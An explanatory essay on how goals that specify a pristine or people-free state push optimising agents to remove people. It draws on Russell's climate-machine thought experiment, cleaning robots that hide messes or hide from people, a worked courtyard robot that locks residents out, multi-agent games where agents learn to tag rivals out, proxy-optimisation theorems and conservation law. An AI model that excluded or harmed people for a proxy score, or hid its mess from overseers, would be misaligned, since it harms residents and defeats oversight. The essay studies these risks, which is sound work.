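# Goals that specify a pristine environment, and the pressure they create to remove people

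## What is a goal about the state of a place, and how do people come to count against it?

Some goals describe the condition a place should be in, such as a clean floor, an untouched forest, or air with no more carbon dioxide than it had before industry. Governments, charities and householders pursue such goals all the time, and engineers now give them to machines. People change the places they live in, so removing people can sometimes bring the goal closer.

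In 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described to BBC Radio 4 a hypothetical climate control system that is very intelligent and has the task of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial concentration. Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, quotes the system's conclusion: "the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings". Russell added that if the designers forbade it to kill anyone, it might persuade people to have fewer children until, some generations later, no one was left.

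The ban on killing is a constraint, meaning a rule the system may not break, whatever it would gain. It rules out one method of reducing the number of people, but fewer people would still mean less carbon dioxide, so the system still gains from any other method.

The target itself is respectable. A climate restoration movement campaigns to bring carbon dioxide below 300 parts per million (it is now above 420) so that future generations can live well. In Russell's example, the machine is given the target but isn't told why people want it.

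### Objectives, states and plans

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, including people, robots, software, corporations, nations and thermostats. An objective is the rule an agent uses to score outcomes and choose between plans. A plan is a sequence of actions, and a state is a full description of the environment at one moment, including any people in it.

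Russell describes a common design in which the designer supplies a test for the goal state and a cost for each action, and the program searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost that ends in a state that passes the test. This search for the best-scoring plan is called optimisation. Anything the designer left out of the test and the costs has no effect on which plan the program chooses.

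The range of actions a machine can consider matters a great deal. Russell told the Carnegie Council (2020) that chess programs never think of bribing the referee because they are too stupid to consider anything except moves on the board. Similarly, a robot vacuum cleaner is harmless because it can't do anything that would make a family move out. Russell worries that with the wrong objective, a smarter machine produces a worse outcome.

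"Sweep the floor each evening" is a goal about conduct, so an agent that has swept has succeeded even if a child spills flour an hour later. If the goal is instead a state, such as "The floor is clean", the spilled flour counts as a loss no matter who spilled it, and the child becomes one of the things that determine the agent's score.

When the scoring stops also matters. If the floor has to pass inspection only once, the child can't affect the agent's score afterward. Russell's article describes another common design, reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to maximize its reward over time. If every clean hour earns reward, the agent has a continuing incentive to control who comes into the kitchen.

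An agent given a goal about conduct, such as sweeping, can sweep a floor that is already spotless, or sweep around spilled flour because nobody mentioned mopping. Avoiding these failures is a large part of the appeal of goals about states, which let the designer describe the result and leave the method to the agent.

Robotics researchers have made a standard task out of goals about the state of a place. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring robots on the basic problem of bringing a physical environment into a specified state. The designer can specify that state by giving the positions of objects, providing images, describing it in language, or letting the robot experience the place in its finished condition. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), every version of the task built by then was set in a household, and the start and the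 goal differed only in the positions and attributes of objects, so people were not part of the goal.

The general definition of rearrangement is wider. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) still treats rearrangement as a class that covers most of what researchers in the field want robots to do, and notes that the state may include the agents in a scene as well as the objects. On that reading, a goal could also specify a person's position.

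### Three ways for people to count against the goal

Many goals about the state of a place don't work against people. The goal "the table is laid for six", for example, only makes sense if six people are coming. Problems arise mostly with the pristine-state objective, which scores a place by how close it is to an untouched or clean condition. People can lose out under such an objective in three ways.

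Exclusion by definition means that the target condition itself requires the absence of people, or of signs of them. Suppose a homeowner shows a robot the estate agent's photograph of the living room, with nobody in it, and asks the robot to make the room look like that. A grandmother on the sofa is then a difference between the room and the picture, just as a cushion on the floor would be. The homeowner never meant to exclude her. This seems to me the most likely way for the problem to arise in a household robot, since images are a common way to specify goals.

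With exclusion by cause, the target does not mention people, but what they do moves the place away from it. The kitchen counter must be free of crumbs, and a boy makes toast every morning. The boy himself costs nothing; his toast does. So the agent has options. It can wipe the counter after him, or hide the bread, or keep him out of the kitchen, and the choice depends on which is cheapest. (When removal wins that comparison is a formal question, and the next section takes it up.)

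Exclusion by omission means that the objective gives people no value, so the system sacrifices their interests whenever they conflict with something the objective does value. For example, a home system has to clear the smell of fresh paint by morning, and in January it opens every window, including the one above a sleeping baby. The baby doesn't cause the smell, but the objective gives no value to keeping her warm, so the system opens her window to clear the smell slightly faster.

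*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes this last mechanism in general terms. An agent whose objective covers one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, and may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. In the paper's running example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might cover messes over, switch off its own vision, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new ones. Hiding from people is milder than removing them, but both come from the same reward.

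The routes combine, and I think Russell's climate example needs two of them. People emit carbon dioxide, so removing them would help the machine meet its target (cause). The objective gives their lives no value, so nothing offsets that gain (omission). Exclusion by definition plays no part, because a concentration of gas is compatible with any number of people. If people count against a goal by cause, they can change what they do, and cleaner power stations would serve the climate target too. But if the target is an empty room, the people in it can't help meet it by behaving better, so someone has to rewrite the target.

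The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal and yet fail to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell quotes this in an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, and answers that the machine may know its plan hurts people. If the designers left that harm out of the objective, knowing this does not change which plan it chooses.

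The psychologist Steven Pinker made a different objection in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a debate with Russell for the Future of Life Institute. He called single-goal scenarios self-refuting. He argued that nobody designs even a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, since it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He added that no sane engineer would hand the planet's infrastructure to an untested machine with one sketchy goal.

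Russell replied that the number of goals is irrelevant, because any set of goals produces a single ranking of possible futures, and the designers will have left something out of it. His example was the colour of the sky. Nobody lists it among human values, because nobody is proposing to change it, but people would be furious if someone turned it orange with pink stripes. He added that an optimiser will typically push the omitted things to extreme values, because doing so achieves a little more of whatever is on the list.

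Russell has the stronger argument about omission, but human survival is a much less obscure value than the colour of the sky, and a designer who forgot it would be the careless engineer Pinker finds so hard to believe in. A designer could more easily forget smaller things, such as whether people may sit in the courtyard or walk through the wood. Pinker's point is about likelihood, and on that he and Russell disagree less than they seem to. In the same debate, Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings.

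In the 2019 example, someone writes down the machine's objective. That doesn't quite describe large language models, which learn by predicting human text. Russell told the World Economic Forum in 2023 that it was reasonable to assume such models pick up goals of their own from the text they imitate. This could either reduce or increase the pressure to remove people. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has probably learned that a tidy courtyard may have people in it, but nobody has written that down as its objective, and nobody can look it up.

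### Why look at conservation?

Institutions pursued such goals on inhabited land long before anyone gave them to machines. A protected area is land or sea that law or custom sets aside for conservation. Its rules may be strict enough to admit only rangers and scientists, or loose enough to let villages and grazing continue inside it.

Displacement occurs when the rules for a place conflict with how its residents live, and it can involve two kinds of loss. Some people lose their homes because officials make them leave, by force if necessary. Others keep their homes but lose access to the land they depend on for their livelihood, so they can no longer graze animals, fish or collect firewood there. This second loss is easier to overlook. In *Eviction for Conservation*, Brockington and Igoe (2006) call eviction the most violent thing a state can do to law-abiding citizens, but they also warn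 that it is not the most prevalent problem for people in and around protected areas, and that focusing on it can draw attention away from more pressing ones.

The case for using the history of conservation as evidence starts from Russell's broad definition of an agent. If a nation can be an agent, so can a parks department with a statute. Russell himself told the NZ Herald to think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with a fixed objective, profit, which has "outwitted the rest of the human race". Conservation is a better example than oil for this question because its goals are often written down and concern the condition of particular places, many of which were inhabited, and because the record covers more than a century and many countries.

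Conservation also offers something like a natural test of what happens when an institution pursues a written goal harder. *Conservation, Human Rights, and Poverty Reduction* (Brockington and colleagues, 2006) notes that much of the occupation and use of protected land is illegal on paper, and people stay because nobody enforces the rules. The paper warns that millions could become refugees as enforcement tightens, and cites reports that nearly four million people in India faced eviction after changes to protected-area policy. The people were safe only while the institution was bad at pursuing its goal, which is uncomfortably close to Russell's remark about smarter machines.

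The comparison has weaknesses, though. Pinker responded to the fossil fuel analogy with a simpler explanation, that people like energy and fossil fuels are the most convenient source of it. Parks call for the same caution, because officials have mixed motives. A government that clears a forest of its residents may want a pristine forest, but it may also want to earn tourist revenue, control a border, or get rid of a minority it dislikes. Governments also move people for dams and roads, and *Conservation and Displacement*, a 2009 overview, compares that kind of displacement with displacement for conservation. So an eviction from a park doesn't by itself show that the goal of pristine land was responsible.

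Brockington and Igoe compiled nearly 250 reports of eviction and saw signs that the problem was concentrated in a few regions of the world, though they judged the quality of the literature to be "not great". Protected areas exist nearly everywhere, so either the reporting is patchy or a pristine goal leads to eviction only in combination with something else, such as a weak legal position for the residents.

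Officials also answer to courts and voters. The magazine Current Conservation observes that independent field research makes an accountable bureaucracy more likely, and that equity and justice now influence conservation in India more than they used to. A ranger can choose to ignore a violation and a judge can halt a removal, but an AI system has such checks only if somebody builds them.

These differences don't all point in the same direction, so we can't say simply that the human record understates or overstates the danger from machines. Conscience and courts hold institutions back, while greed and prejudice push them further than their written goals require. The available methods also differ. A parks department mostly has fences and guards, but for a capable climate system, removing carbon dioxide from the air might be easier than doing anything about people.

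## When does removing people become an agent's best plan?

Suppose a robot keeps a courtyard clean for the four people who live around it. Each resident drops 3 pieces of litter an hour, 12 in total, and the robot clears each piece after an average of 5 minutes, or a twelfth of an hour. So on average, one piece is on the ground at any time.

The robot loses 1 point for each hour that each piece of litter lies in the courtyard. While the residents come and go, it loses 1 point an hour. It can instead lock the gate while everyone is out. It then loses 20 points once, for the time and energy this takes, and no more litter falls. The objective assigns no value to the residents, so the robot loses no further points for shutting them out.

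The better plan depends on how far ahead the robot counts points. Over a four-hour morning, it would lose 4 points by cleaning and 20 by locking the gate, so it cleans. Over a full day, it would lose 24 points by cleaning and still only 20 by locking, so it locks the gate. The two plans tie at 20 hours, and locking is better over any longer period.

Many learning agents have no fixed horizon and instead use a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that makes each hour count for less than the hour before. This hour's litter counts in full, the next hour's is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. An agent that cleans forever therefore loses 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) points, which is more than 20 when γ exceeds 0.95.

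A discount factor of 0.95 makes a robot short-sighted because it compounds every hour, so litter a day from now counts 29% as much as litter now. A robot that gives tomorrow half the weight of today has an hourly factor of about 0.97, which is high enough that it locks the residents out.

### Better cleaning and cheaper locks

Suppose engineers improve the robot. They could make it clean twice as fast, so that each piece lies on the ground for only 2.5 minutes, or make it better at locking gates, so that it loses only 5 points for locking them.

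| Robot | Points lost per hour with the gate open | Cost of locking | Horizon beyond which locking wins | Hourly discount factor above which locking wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 20 | 20 hours | 0.95 |
| Cleans twice as fast | 0.5 | 20 | 40 hours | 0.975 |
| Locks more cheaply | 1 | 5 | 5 hours | 0.8 |
| Both improvements | 0.5 | 5 | 10 hours | 0.9 |

Greater capability can therefore raise or lower the pressure to remove people. Faster cleaning lowers it because the robot loses less by letting the residents stay, while easier locking raises it because the robot loses less by keeping them out. The robot with both improvements locks the gate sooner than the original did, because its loss from locking fell by more than its loss from cleaning.

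A better planner also has more options. One might be to put out bins. Suppose the robot loses 4 points by doing this, and the bins cut littering by three quarters. It would then lose only a quarter of a point an hour, and locking would score higher only after 64 hours. But the same planner might also have the option of hanging up a sign that says "Closed for cleaning". If the robot loses 1 point by doing that and the residents obey the sign, it makes up the loss in an hour.

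None of these changes removes the threshold. If the residents lower the robot's score at all, and the robot counts every future hour in full, locking becomes the better plan over a long enough horizon.

### Agents that learned to remove each other

Learning agents have found plans of this kind in simple computer games. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) introduced the Gathering game, in which two agents collect apples for reward. Each can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target from the game for a set time. Agents get no reward for a hit, so removing the other agent helps only because the remaining one then has all the apples to itself. Much like the gate, the beam takes time that the agent could have spent gathering, but gives it a period without the other player.

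DeepMind's researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed away. When training changed how often the agents fired, it almost always made them fire more. DeepMind (2017) contrasted the game with traditional models in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. In this game, an agent had to learn the whole sequence of moves needed to remove a rival.

DeepMind explained, in a passage quoted by the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2017), that when there are fewer apples, agents learn that it may be better to tag the other player and have some time alone with what's left. Agents capable of more complex strategies fired more often, however many apples there were. Yet in Wolfpack, a second game in which the agents play wolves that have to work together, the more complex agents could also be more cooperative, so here too greater capability could lead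 to either more conflict or more cooperation.

Another game is closer to the pristine-state case, because the players can deplete the resource they depend on. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), how fast apples grow back depends on how many are left nearby, and agents can tag each other with a beam that removes the target for 25 time steps. When the researchers took the beam away, the group's sustainability score ended considerably lower. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), which uses a similar game, suggests that tagging can reduce the effective size of the group and so ease the conflict over the apples. Removing others may therefore be an effective way for an agent to protect a resource.

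Removal harms the group as well. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which uses Gathering to test policies written by language models, notes that aggression wastes time and lowers total welfare.

These games are toy worlds, and their players compete for the same reward, unlike residents and a cleaning robot. But the games show that an agent can learn to remove others even when nobody has rewarded it for doing so.

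### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

The courtyard example is a single case with convenient numbers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a more general model of a robot whose objective covers only part of what people care about.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. True value U is a continuous function that rises with every attribute. A resource limit restricts the possible states to those where C ≤ 0. The function C is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so once the resources are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum.

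The human can't write down everything in U, so they give the robot a proxy, an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, through possible states, towards the highest proxy score it can reach. The model has no other assumptions about the robot's path.

Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes. If optimisation converges, meaning that the world settles towards a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

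Suppose the robot has settled on the state with the highest proxy score, but some attribute the proxy leaves out, say seating for the residents, is still above its minimum. The robot could remove a little of the seating without changing the score, which would free some of the resource. It could then use that resource on an attribute the proxy includes, and the score would go up. This contradicts the assumption that the score was already the highest possible.

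In a minimal example, a forest has two attributes, naturalness n and human use h, and neither can go below 0. The resource limit is n² + h² ≤ 100, and true value is n + h. The forest starts at (6, 8), which is at the limit and has a value of 14. An agent that optimises n alone moves the forest to (10, 0), which eliminates human use and lowers the value to 10.

As the agent moves along the limit, the forest's value rises slightly at first, to a maximum of about 14.14 where n and h are both about 7.07. It is back to 14 at (8, 6) and keeps falling after that. Raising n from 6 to 7 lowers human use by 0.86, but raising it from 9 to 10 lowers human use by 4.36. The agent gives h no value, so it makes the last trade as readily as the first.

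Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a content recommendation example with four attributes and a limit on the sum of their squares. The designers' proxy includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises, levels off and then drops quickly.

### How bad can it get?

The empty forest is still worth 10, so reaching a minimum isn't necessarily a disaster. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which optimisation can reduce value by any amount. The condition is that, for every level of value u, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least u is compact, which here means that it has a definite edge in every direction and includes that edge. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.

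Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee about every incomplete proxy. For any attribute the proxy omits and any level of true value, however low, optimising the proxy is certain to bring true value down to that level or below if the attribute's minimum is low enough.

How much true value is lost depends heavily on how low the variable the agent ignores can go. The forest example's sum of squares can't show this, because the sum rises again when h goes below zero. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, uses a constraint that also works for negative numbers, 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with a true value of x + y. If y can't go below 0, an agent that optimises x alone ends with x at about 4.25. If the minimum of y is lowered to −10, the agent drives y all the way down, and x rises to about 4.32. The agent gains about 0.07 of x but loses 10 of y,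 so true value falls from about 4.25 to about −5.7.

If y measures how the residents are doing, then 0 might mean that they no longer use the place, and −10 that they are destitute or dead. An agent indifferent to y will lower it from 0 to −10 for a tiny gain.

Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. Theorem 2 describes what would happen if the minimums were low enough, and in a real case they may not be. The starting point also matters. By the model's own measure, a neglected forest at (4, 5) is worth 9, and an agent that optimises n alone improves it to 10 by moving it to (10, 0), where no people remain.

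Compactness also fails whenever true value has a floor, because then every possible state is worth at least the floor and the set is unbounded in some directions. Neth points out that proxies can still do harm in these cases. Theorem 1 doesn't need compactness, so the agent still drives the unmentioned attributes to their minimums.

He proposes replacing it with a condition called Actual Balance. Some attribute left out of the proxy must be above its minimum today, and every possible state where that attribute is at its minimum must be worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than at the start. The forest at (6, 8) meets the condition because it can be worth at most 10 when h is 0, but the neglected forest at (4, 5) does not.

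This is probably the more useful test for a real place, because people can argue about whether the place is better as it is now than it could ever be with nobody using it. Amodei and colleagues give a general reason to expect that it often is. Our surroundings already suit our preferences fairly well, so a random change is more likely to harm than to help. That reasoning is weaker for a poisoned river or an overgrazed hillside, which people already want to change.

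### Where the assumptions fail

The model's assumptions partly create the conflict it is used to study. Trade-offs are unavoidable because all the attributes draw on one shared limit and the proxy always rewards more of whatever it mentions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make things worse. The result depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that some gap between proxy and intended goal is inevitable, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

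For any particular place, it helps to check the assumptions one at a time.

Real goals may be bounded. Suppose the forest's managers want naturalness of 7 and give no credit for more. An agent can reach that target with h still at 7.14, for a total of about 14.14, slightly better than the start. Theorem 1 no longer applies, because its proof relies on spare resources being able to raise the score. But once the agent has met the target, the score is the same whether h is 7 or 0, so people are safe only if the easiest way to reach the target happens to leave them alone.

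A bound also helps in the courtyard, but only partly. Suppose the robot loses 1 point an hour only while more than three pieces of litter are on the ground. If residents drop litter at random moments and the robot still takes an average of 5 minutes to deal with each piece, the litter exceeds that limit about 2% of the time. Locking the gate then gives a better score only after roughly 1,050 hours, or six weeks, instead of 20 hours. A robot that runs for years would still lock the gate to avoid the occasional penalty.

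People might not compete for the resource. Suppose the forest has separate limits, n ≤ 10 and h ≤ 10. Reducing human use then frees nothing that the agent could use to increase naturalness, so the proof of Theorem 1 fails. The agent can reach n = 10 and leave h at 8, for a total of 18, so it has no reason either to remove people or to avoid removing them. The courtyard equivalent is residents who drop no litter, since locking them out would lose the robot 20 points and gain it nothing. Residents who also maintain the courtyard would raise the robot's score, so locking them out would lose it more points.

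The proxy and true value can also agree even when two goods compete. Neth gives an example in which the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Moving a unit from x to y raises both the proxy and true value, so maximising one maximises the other. A small seabird colony might be like this if walking through it benefits visitors only a little and harms the birds a lot.

The model also lets the robot trade attributes freely, while a real agent's actions tend to affect several attributes at once. Clearing a fallen tree from a path, for example, might improve drainage and also help walkers. A weak agent may never find an action that improves one thing people care about at the expense of another, but a stronger one might, so greater capability can create competition between attributes that didn't compete in practice before.

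Optimisation may stop early. If the agent working on the forest moves along the limit and stops anywhere between n = 6 and n = 8, the forest is worth at least as much as it was at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose deciding when to stop by using sensitivity, which is how much true value changes for each unit of resource spent on an attribute. At (6, 8), the sensitivity of naturalness is 1/12 and that of human use is 1/16, so it makes sense to optimise naturalness for a while. Once n passes 7.07, human use is more sensitive, and the human should change the proxy or switch the robot off.

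Their guarantee requires a robot that gives up human use (h) only to gain naturalness (n), and wastes nothing. Without that assumption, the robot might destroy a great deal of h for almost no gain in n, and in the worst case the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They also consider a robot that has to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was. In their model this prevents the harm, but in the forest it also prevents any gain in n, because n is already as high as it can go with h fixed at 8.

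Neth prefers a looser version, in which people optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. This requires noticing whether true value is rising or falling, but not measuring it exactly. He admits that this can be hard, since the effects may be delayed and things may be getting worse for an unrelated reason.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also gives a formal argument for moderation. It compares capable agents with agents that know nothing about their environment, such as an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. An ignorant agent is useless but mostly harmless. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes does catastrophically worse than an ignorant one, unless its designers supply an impractical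 amount of information about what people want.

They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that, under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want is enough for some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, to do better than ignorance. The law doesn't specify where a designer should stop optimising.

The catastrophe result depends on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help you predict the value of another. An extended version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. That seems too pessimistic for a courtyard, since an agent could learn that one with three people in it is worth about as much as one with four.

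Adding people to the objective doesn't remove the need for limits, because the agent may still weigh people wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show that a proxy can include every attribute and still lead to the worst of the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In the forest, (10, 0) is one of those worst states. They show that such proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. They too suggest designs that limit how hard a system optimises.

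Stopping early works best when the harm builds up gradually. Naturalness might rise from 6 to 8 over several years, which gives people time to notice they are losing the use of the forest. But locking the courtyard gate takes a single step. The number of residents inside goes from four to none, the litter score improves within minutes, and anyone who checks only the score will think the robot is doing well.

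## How did land without people become a goal of conservation?

Park managers get their goals from laws and expert reports that describe the condition the land should be in, much as the courtyard robot gets its litter score from an engineer. Three influential examples are an American report from 1963, an American law from 1964 and an Indian law from 1972. They exclude people in different ways, which affects whether residents could stay by changing what they do.

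### Wilderness as a place to visit

In the *Wilderness Act* (1964), the U.S. Congress defined wilderness as an area "where man himself is a visitor who does not remain", without permanent improvements or human habitation. Land would not qualify if a family lived there, even if they had not felled a tree in a century. Campers would not disqualify it, because Congress wanted the American people to use and enjoy these areas and asked for "outstanding opportunities for solitude" or primitive recreation.

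An agency guided only by this definition could satisfy it by moving people out. But Congress also constrained the agencies. The Secretary of Agriculture may acquire private land inside a wilderness only if the owner agrees or Congress specifically authorizes it. The government must give an owner whose land is surrounded by national forest wilderness either access to that land or federal land of about equal value. Ranchers who already grazed livestock in these forests may continue. The definition also covers only federal land, so a private homestead inside a wilderness is not legally part of it.

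Some of the exceptions are hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of wilderness. Until the end of 1983, prospectors could stake claims for new mines in national forest wilderness, where nobody was supposed to live, and the President can still authorize reservoirs and power lines there. Most of the exceptions protect rights and economic interests that existed in 1964, but the Act doesn't mention Native Americans, who had lived on much of this land. They had to rely on whatever rights treaties and other laws gave them.

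### A picture of the land before Europeans

In 1963, an advisory board chaired by the zoologist A. Starker Leopold responded to the US Secretary of the Interior, who had asked how parks should remove surplus elk and other hoofed animals. The board said it could judge a method only against a goal, and proposed one. The Leopold Report, which the National Park Service publishes as *Wildlife Management in the National Parks*, recommended that each park's plant and animal communities be kept, or if necessary restored, as they were when the place was "first visited by the white man".

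This goal specifies what state the land should be in. The board adopted its definition of management from a 1962 world conference on parks, which defined it as any activity directed toward "achieving or maintaining a given condition".

People had been hunting, planting and setting fires in North America for thousands of years before Europeans arrived, and had partly shaped the land the Europeans found. The board's target, however, consists only of plants and animals. The board attributed the open forests of the Sierra Nevada to "natural ground fires", whereas many ecologists now think Native burning helped to keep them open. The chapter on goals refers to Native people once. In arguing that tourists should be able to see antelope, it says that mountain men fed the animals to Native women, for whom it uses a slur.

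Native people lose out because the picture of early America includes the antelope but not the people who hunted them. The National Park Service's *Preserving Nature in the National Parks*, a history of park management, calls the resulting goal "patriotic, ethnocentric".

Changes to the parks also count against this goal if modern visitors caused them. The board listed roads, trampling, campgrounds and pack animals among the causes of change. It conceded that managers could regulate human use but not eliminate it, and listed this as an obstacle to full restoration, along with extinct species and exotic diseases. If tourists crowded the roads, the board wanted managers to ration tourists rather than widen the roads. It also wanted golf courses and ski lifts removed as soon as possible.

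The board thought managers could create a "reasonable illusion of primitive America" for visitors, and advised them to hide the sights and sounds of their tractors, chainsaws, rifles and flamethrowers. If the goal is partly about what a visitor sees, hiding something can count as progress. Amodei and colleagues imagined an office-cleaning robot that exploits the same loophole by covering messes instead of cleaning them up.

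Howard Zahniser, the Wilderness Act's main author, wanted to leave the land alone and accept what grew there, while the board wanted to restore a scene. *Keeping It Wild 2* (Landres, Barns and colleagues, 2015) quotes his 1963 editorial "Guardians not gardeners", which borrowed the board's phrase about "skill, judgment, and ecologic sensitivity" and applied it to protecting places where natural forces operate without management. The two goals called for different amounts of management, but neither included people living on the land.

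### India's national parks

India's *Wildlife (Protection) Act of 1972* lets a state government create a national park to protect, propagate or develop wildlife or its environment. That purpose doesn't require people to be absent, but the procedure is stricter. Once the state announces its intention to create a park, a district official called the Collector gives people two months to claim rights in the land. The Collector can then exclude the claimed land from the park or acquire the rights with compensation.

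Since a 1991 amendment, the Collector has been able to let people keep their rights in a sanctuary, a looser kind of protected area. Parliament did not extend this option to national parks, which a state can declare only after every right in the land has passed to the state. The chief wildlife warden can still permit someone to live in a national park, but that person has no right to live there. The listed purposes for a permit include wildlife research, photography and tourism, but not herding or farming.

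The Act also prohibits all grazing in national parks. According to the amendment notes to Section 35, the ban originally applied to "cattle", but in 1991 Parliament changed the word to "live-stock", which includes goats, sheep, camels and yaks. The one exception is for an animal that an authorized person uses as a vehicle, which lets a tourist with a permit ride a pony into a park but doesn't let a herder bring in a buffalo.

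People conflict with this goal because of the harm they are presumed to cause. The lawmakers assumed that livestock harm wildlife and wrote that assumption into the law as a flat rule, so a herder can't win an exception by showing that her animals do no harm. Ecologists were later able to test the assumption at Keoladeo, a wetland park in Rajasthan. In sanctuaries, wardens may regulate grazing instead of banning it, and Section 29 of the Act now explicitly protects local communities' use of drinking and household water until officials have settled them.

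Later amendments gave residents of national parks a little more. Since 2003, people living in and around a park may use forest produce that managers remove, but only for personal needs. A 2022 amendment requires the state to arrange other supplies of fuel and fodder until it has settled people's rights. The law now provides for residents' needs, but mostly while the state takes over the land.

### How later measures count people

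None of these texts includes a number that managers can use to judge how they are doing. Scientists have since developed measures that come close to providing one, and people lower the score in nearly all of them.

The four US agencies that manage wilderness track "wilderness character" using a scheme that Landres and colleagues designed. The scheme divides this character into five qualities, such as "natural" and "undeveloped", and each quality into indicators. Every five years, staff record whether each indicator is rising, stable or falling, then combine the results into an overall trend.

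Buildings, dams, motor vehicles, bridges, toilets, meetings with other hikers, and cell-phone coverage can all count against a wilderness. Private land inside the boundary has its own indicator, because an owner could log it or build a lodge or a home. The indicator improves if the agency buys some of that land or an owner agrees not to build.

The scheme makes an exception for cliff dwellings, pit houses and other structures that Indigenous people built before modern settlement. These structures don't lower the score, and if local staff consider them integral to the wilderness, letting them decay lowers it. An empty cliff dwelling can therefore be part of an area's wilderness character, even though an occupied cabin detracts from it.

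Congress told the agencies to let existing grazing continue, yet Landres and colleagues suggest acres of active grazing as a possible measure of damage to natural processes. A manager whose office adopts that measure can't force a rancher out, but the measured trend improves if the rancher quits. Russell found the same mismatch between constraint and score in the climate machine that is forbidden to kill anyone.

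The scheme has one protection for visitors that the other measures lack, although no indicator protects residents in the same way. Restrictions on visitors' behaviour also lower the score, because they reduce the freedom that Congress wanted visitors to have. A manager who closes campsites to increase solitude therefore gains on one indicator and loses on another.

Conservation scientists also use an index called the human footprint, which maps human pressure across the world's land. A common version adds scores for eight things: built environments, cropland, pasture, population density, night lights, railways, major roads and navigable waterways. In 2009 the global average was 6.16. Population density contributed the most, at 2.32, while major roads contributed 1.32 and cropland 0.96.

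The designers reasoned about causes, choosing items that tend to go with damage to nature, but each resident adds to the score just by living there. A village that replants a forest gets the same population score as a village with equally many people that burns one down. Villagers can't improve that score by behaving better, so in practice the index excludes them by definition. The index has separate entries for people and roads, but the total doesn't show which of them produced it. Mines have no entry and register only through things like buildings, roads and lights.

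The best-known measure for forests is the intact forest landscape. *The last frontiers of wilderness* (Potapov, Hansen and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a mosaic of forest and naturally treeless land of at least 500 square kilometres, with "no remotely detected signs of human activity". The University of Maryland adds a minimum width of 10 kilometres and lists settlements first among the influences that disqualify an area.

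The definition excludes "detected" signs of human activity rather than people themselves. The mapping project's own site, Intact Forest Landscapes, notes that many of these forests are home to Indigenous cultures. According to WRI, the World Resources Institute, scattered small-scale shifting cultivation can fall within an intact forest if the plots are too small for satellites to pick up. This gives residents some leeway, which sharper images could remove even if nothing changed on the ground.

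The table shows how each measure would treat a family's house, a group of hikers and a mine.

| Measure | A family's house | Hikers passing through | A mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness character | Lowers the score, even on private land inside the boundary | Lower the score if other visitors meet them | Lowers the score |
| Human footprint | Raises the pressure score through population density | No effect | Raises it only through other items, such as roads and lights |
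| Intact forest landscape | No effect if satellites can't detect it; a visible settlement disqualifies the land | No effect | Disqualifies the land |

The people who measure human pressure mostly worry about logging, roads and invasive species, and their maps are not instructions to reduce the population. Landres and colleagues warn against using the "natural" quality to push an ecosystem towards a fixed past or future condition. The danger is that someone adopts a measure as an objective, because an agent told to minimize the human footprint would find that people are the largest single item in that measure.

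### Cronon's argument

In *The Trouble with Wilderness* (1995), the best-known criticism of the wilderness ideal, the historian William Cronon argued that wilderness is a human creation with a history. Europeans once used the word for desolate places that frightened them. In the nineteenth century, Romantic writers came to see the same places as sacred, and Americans came to see them as the last remnant of the frontier that had supposedly made their nation. The enthusiasts were often wealthy city people. Cronon thought that people who worked the land for a living knew too much about it to make unworked land their ideal.

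Americans set aside many of their early parks after the government had forced Native nations onto reservations. Tourists could then admire the land as if it were in its original state, although people had lived there until recently.

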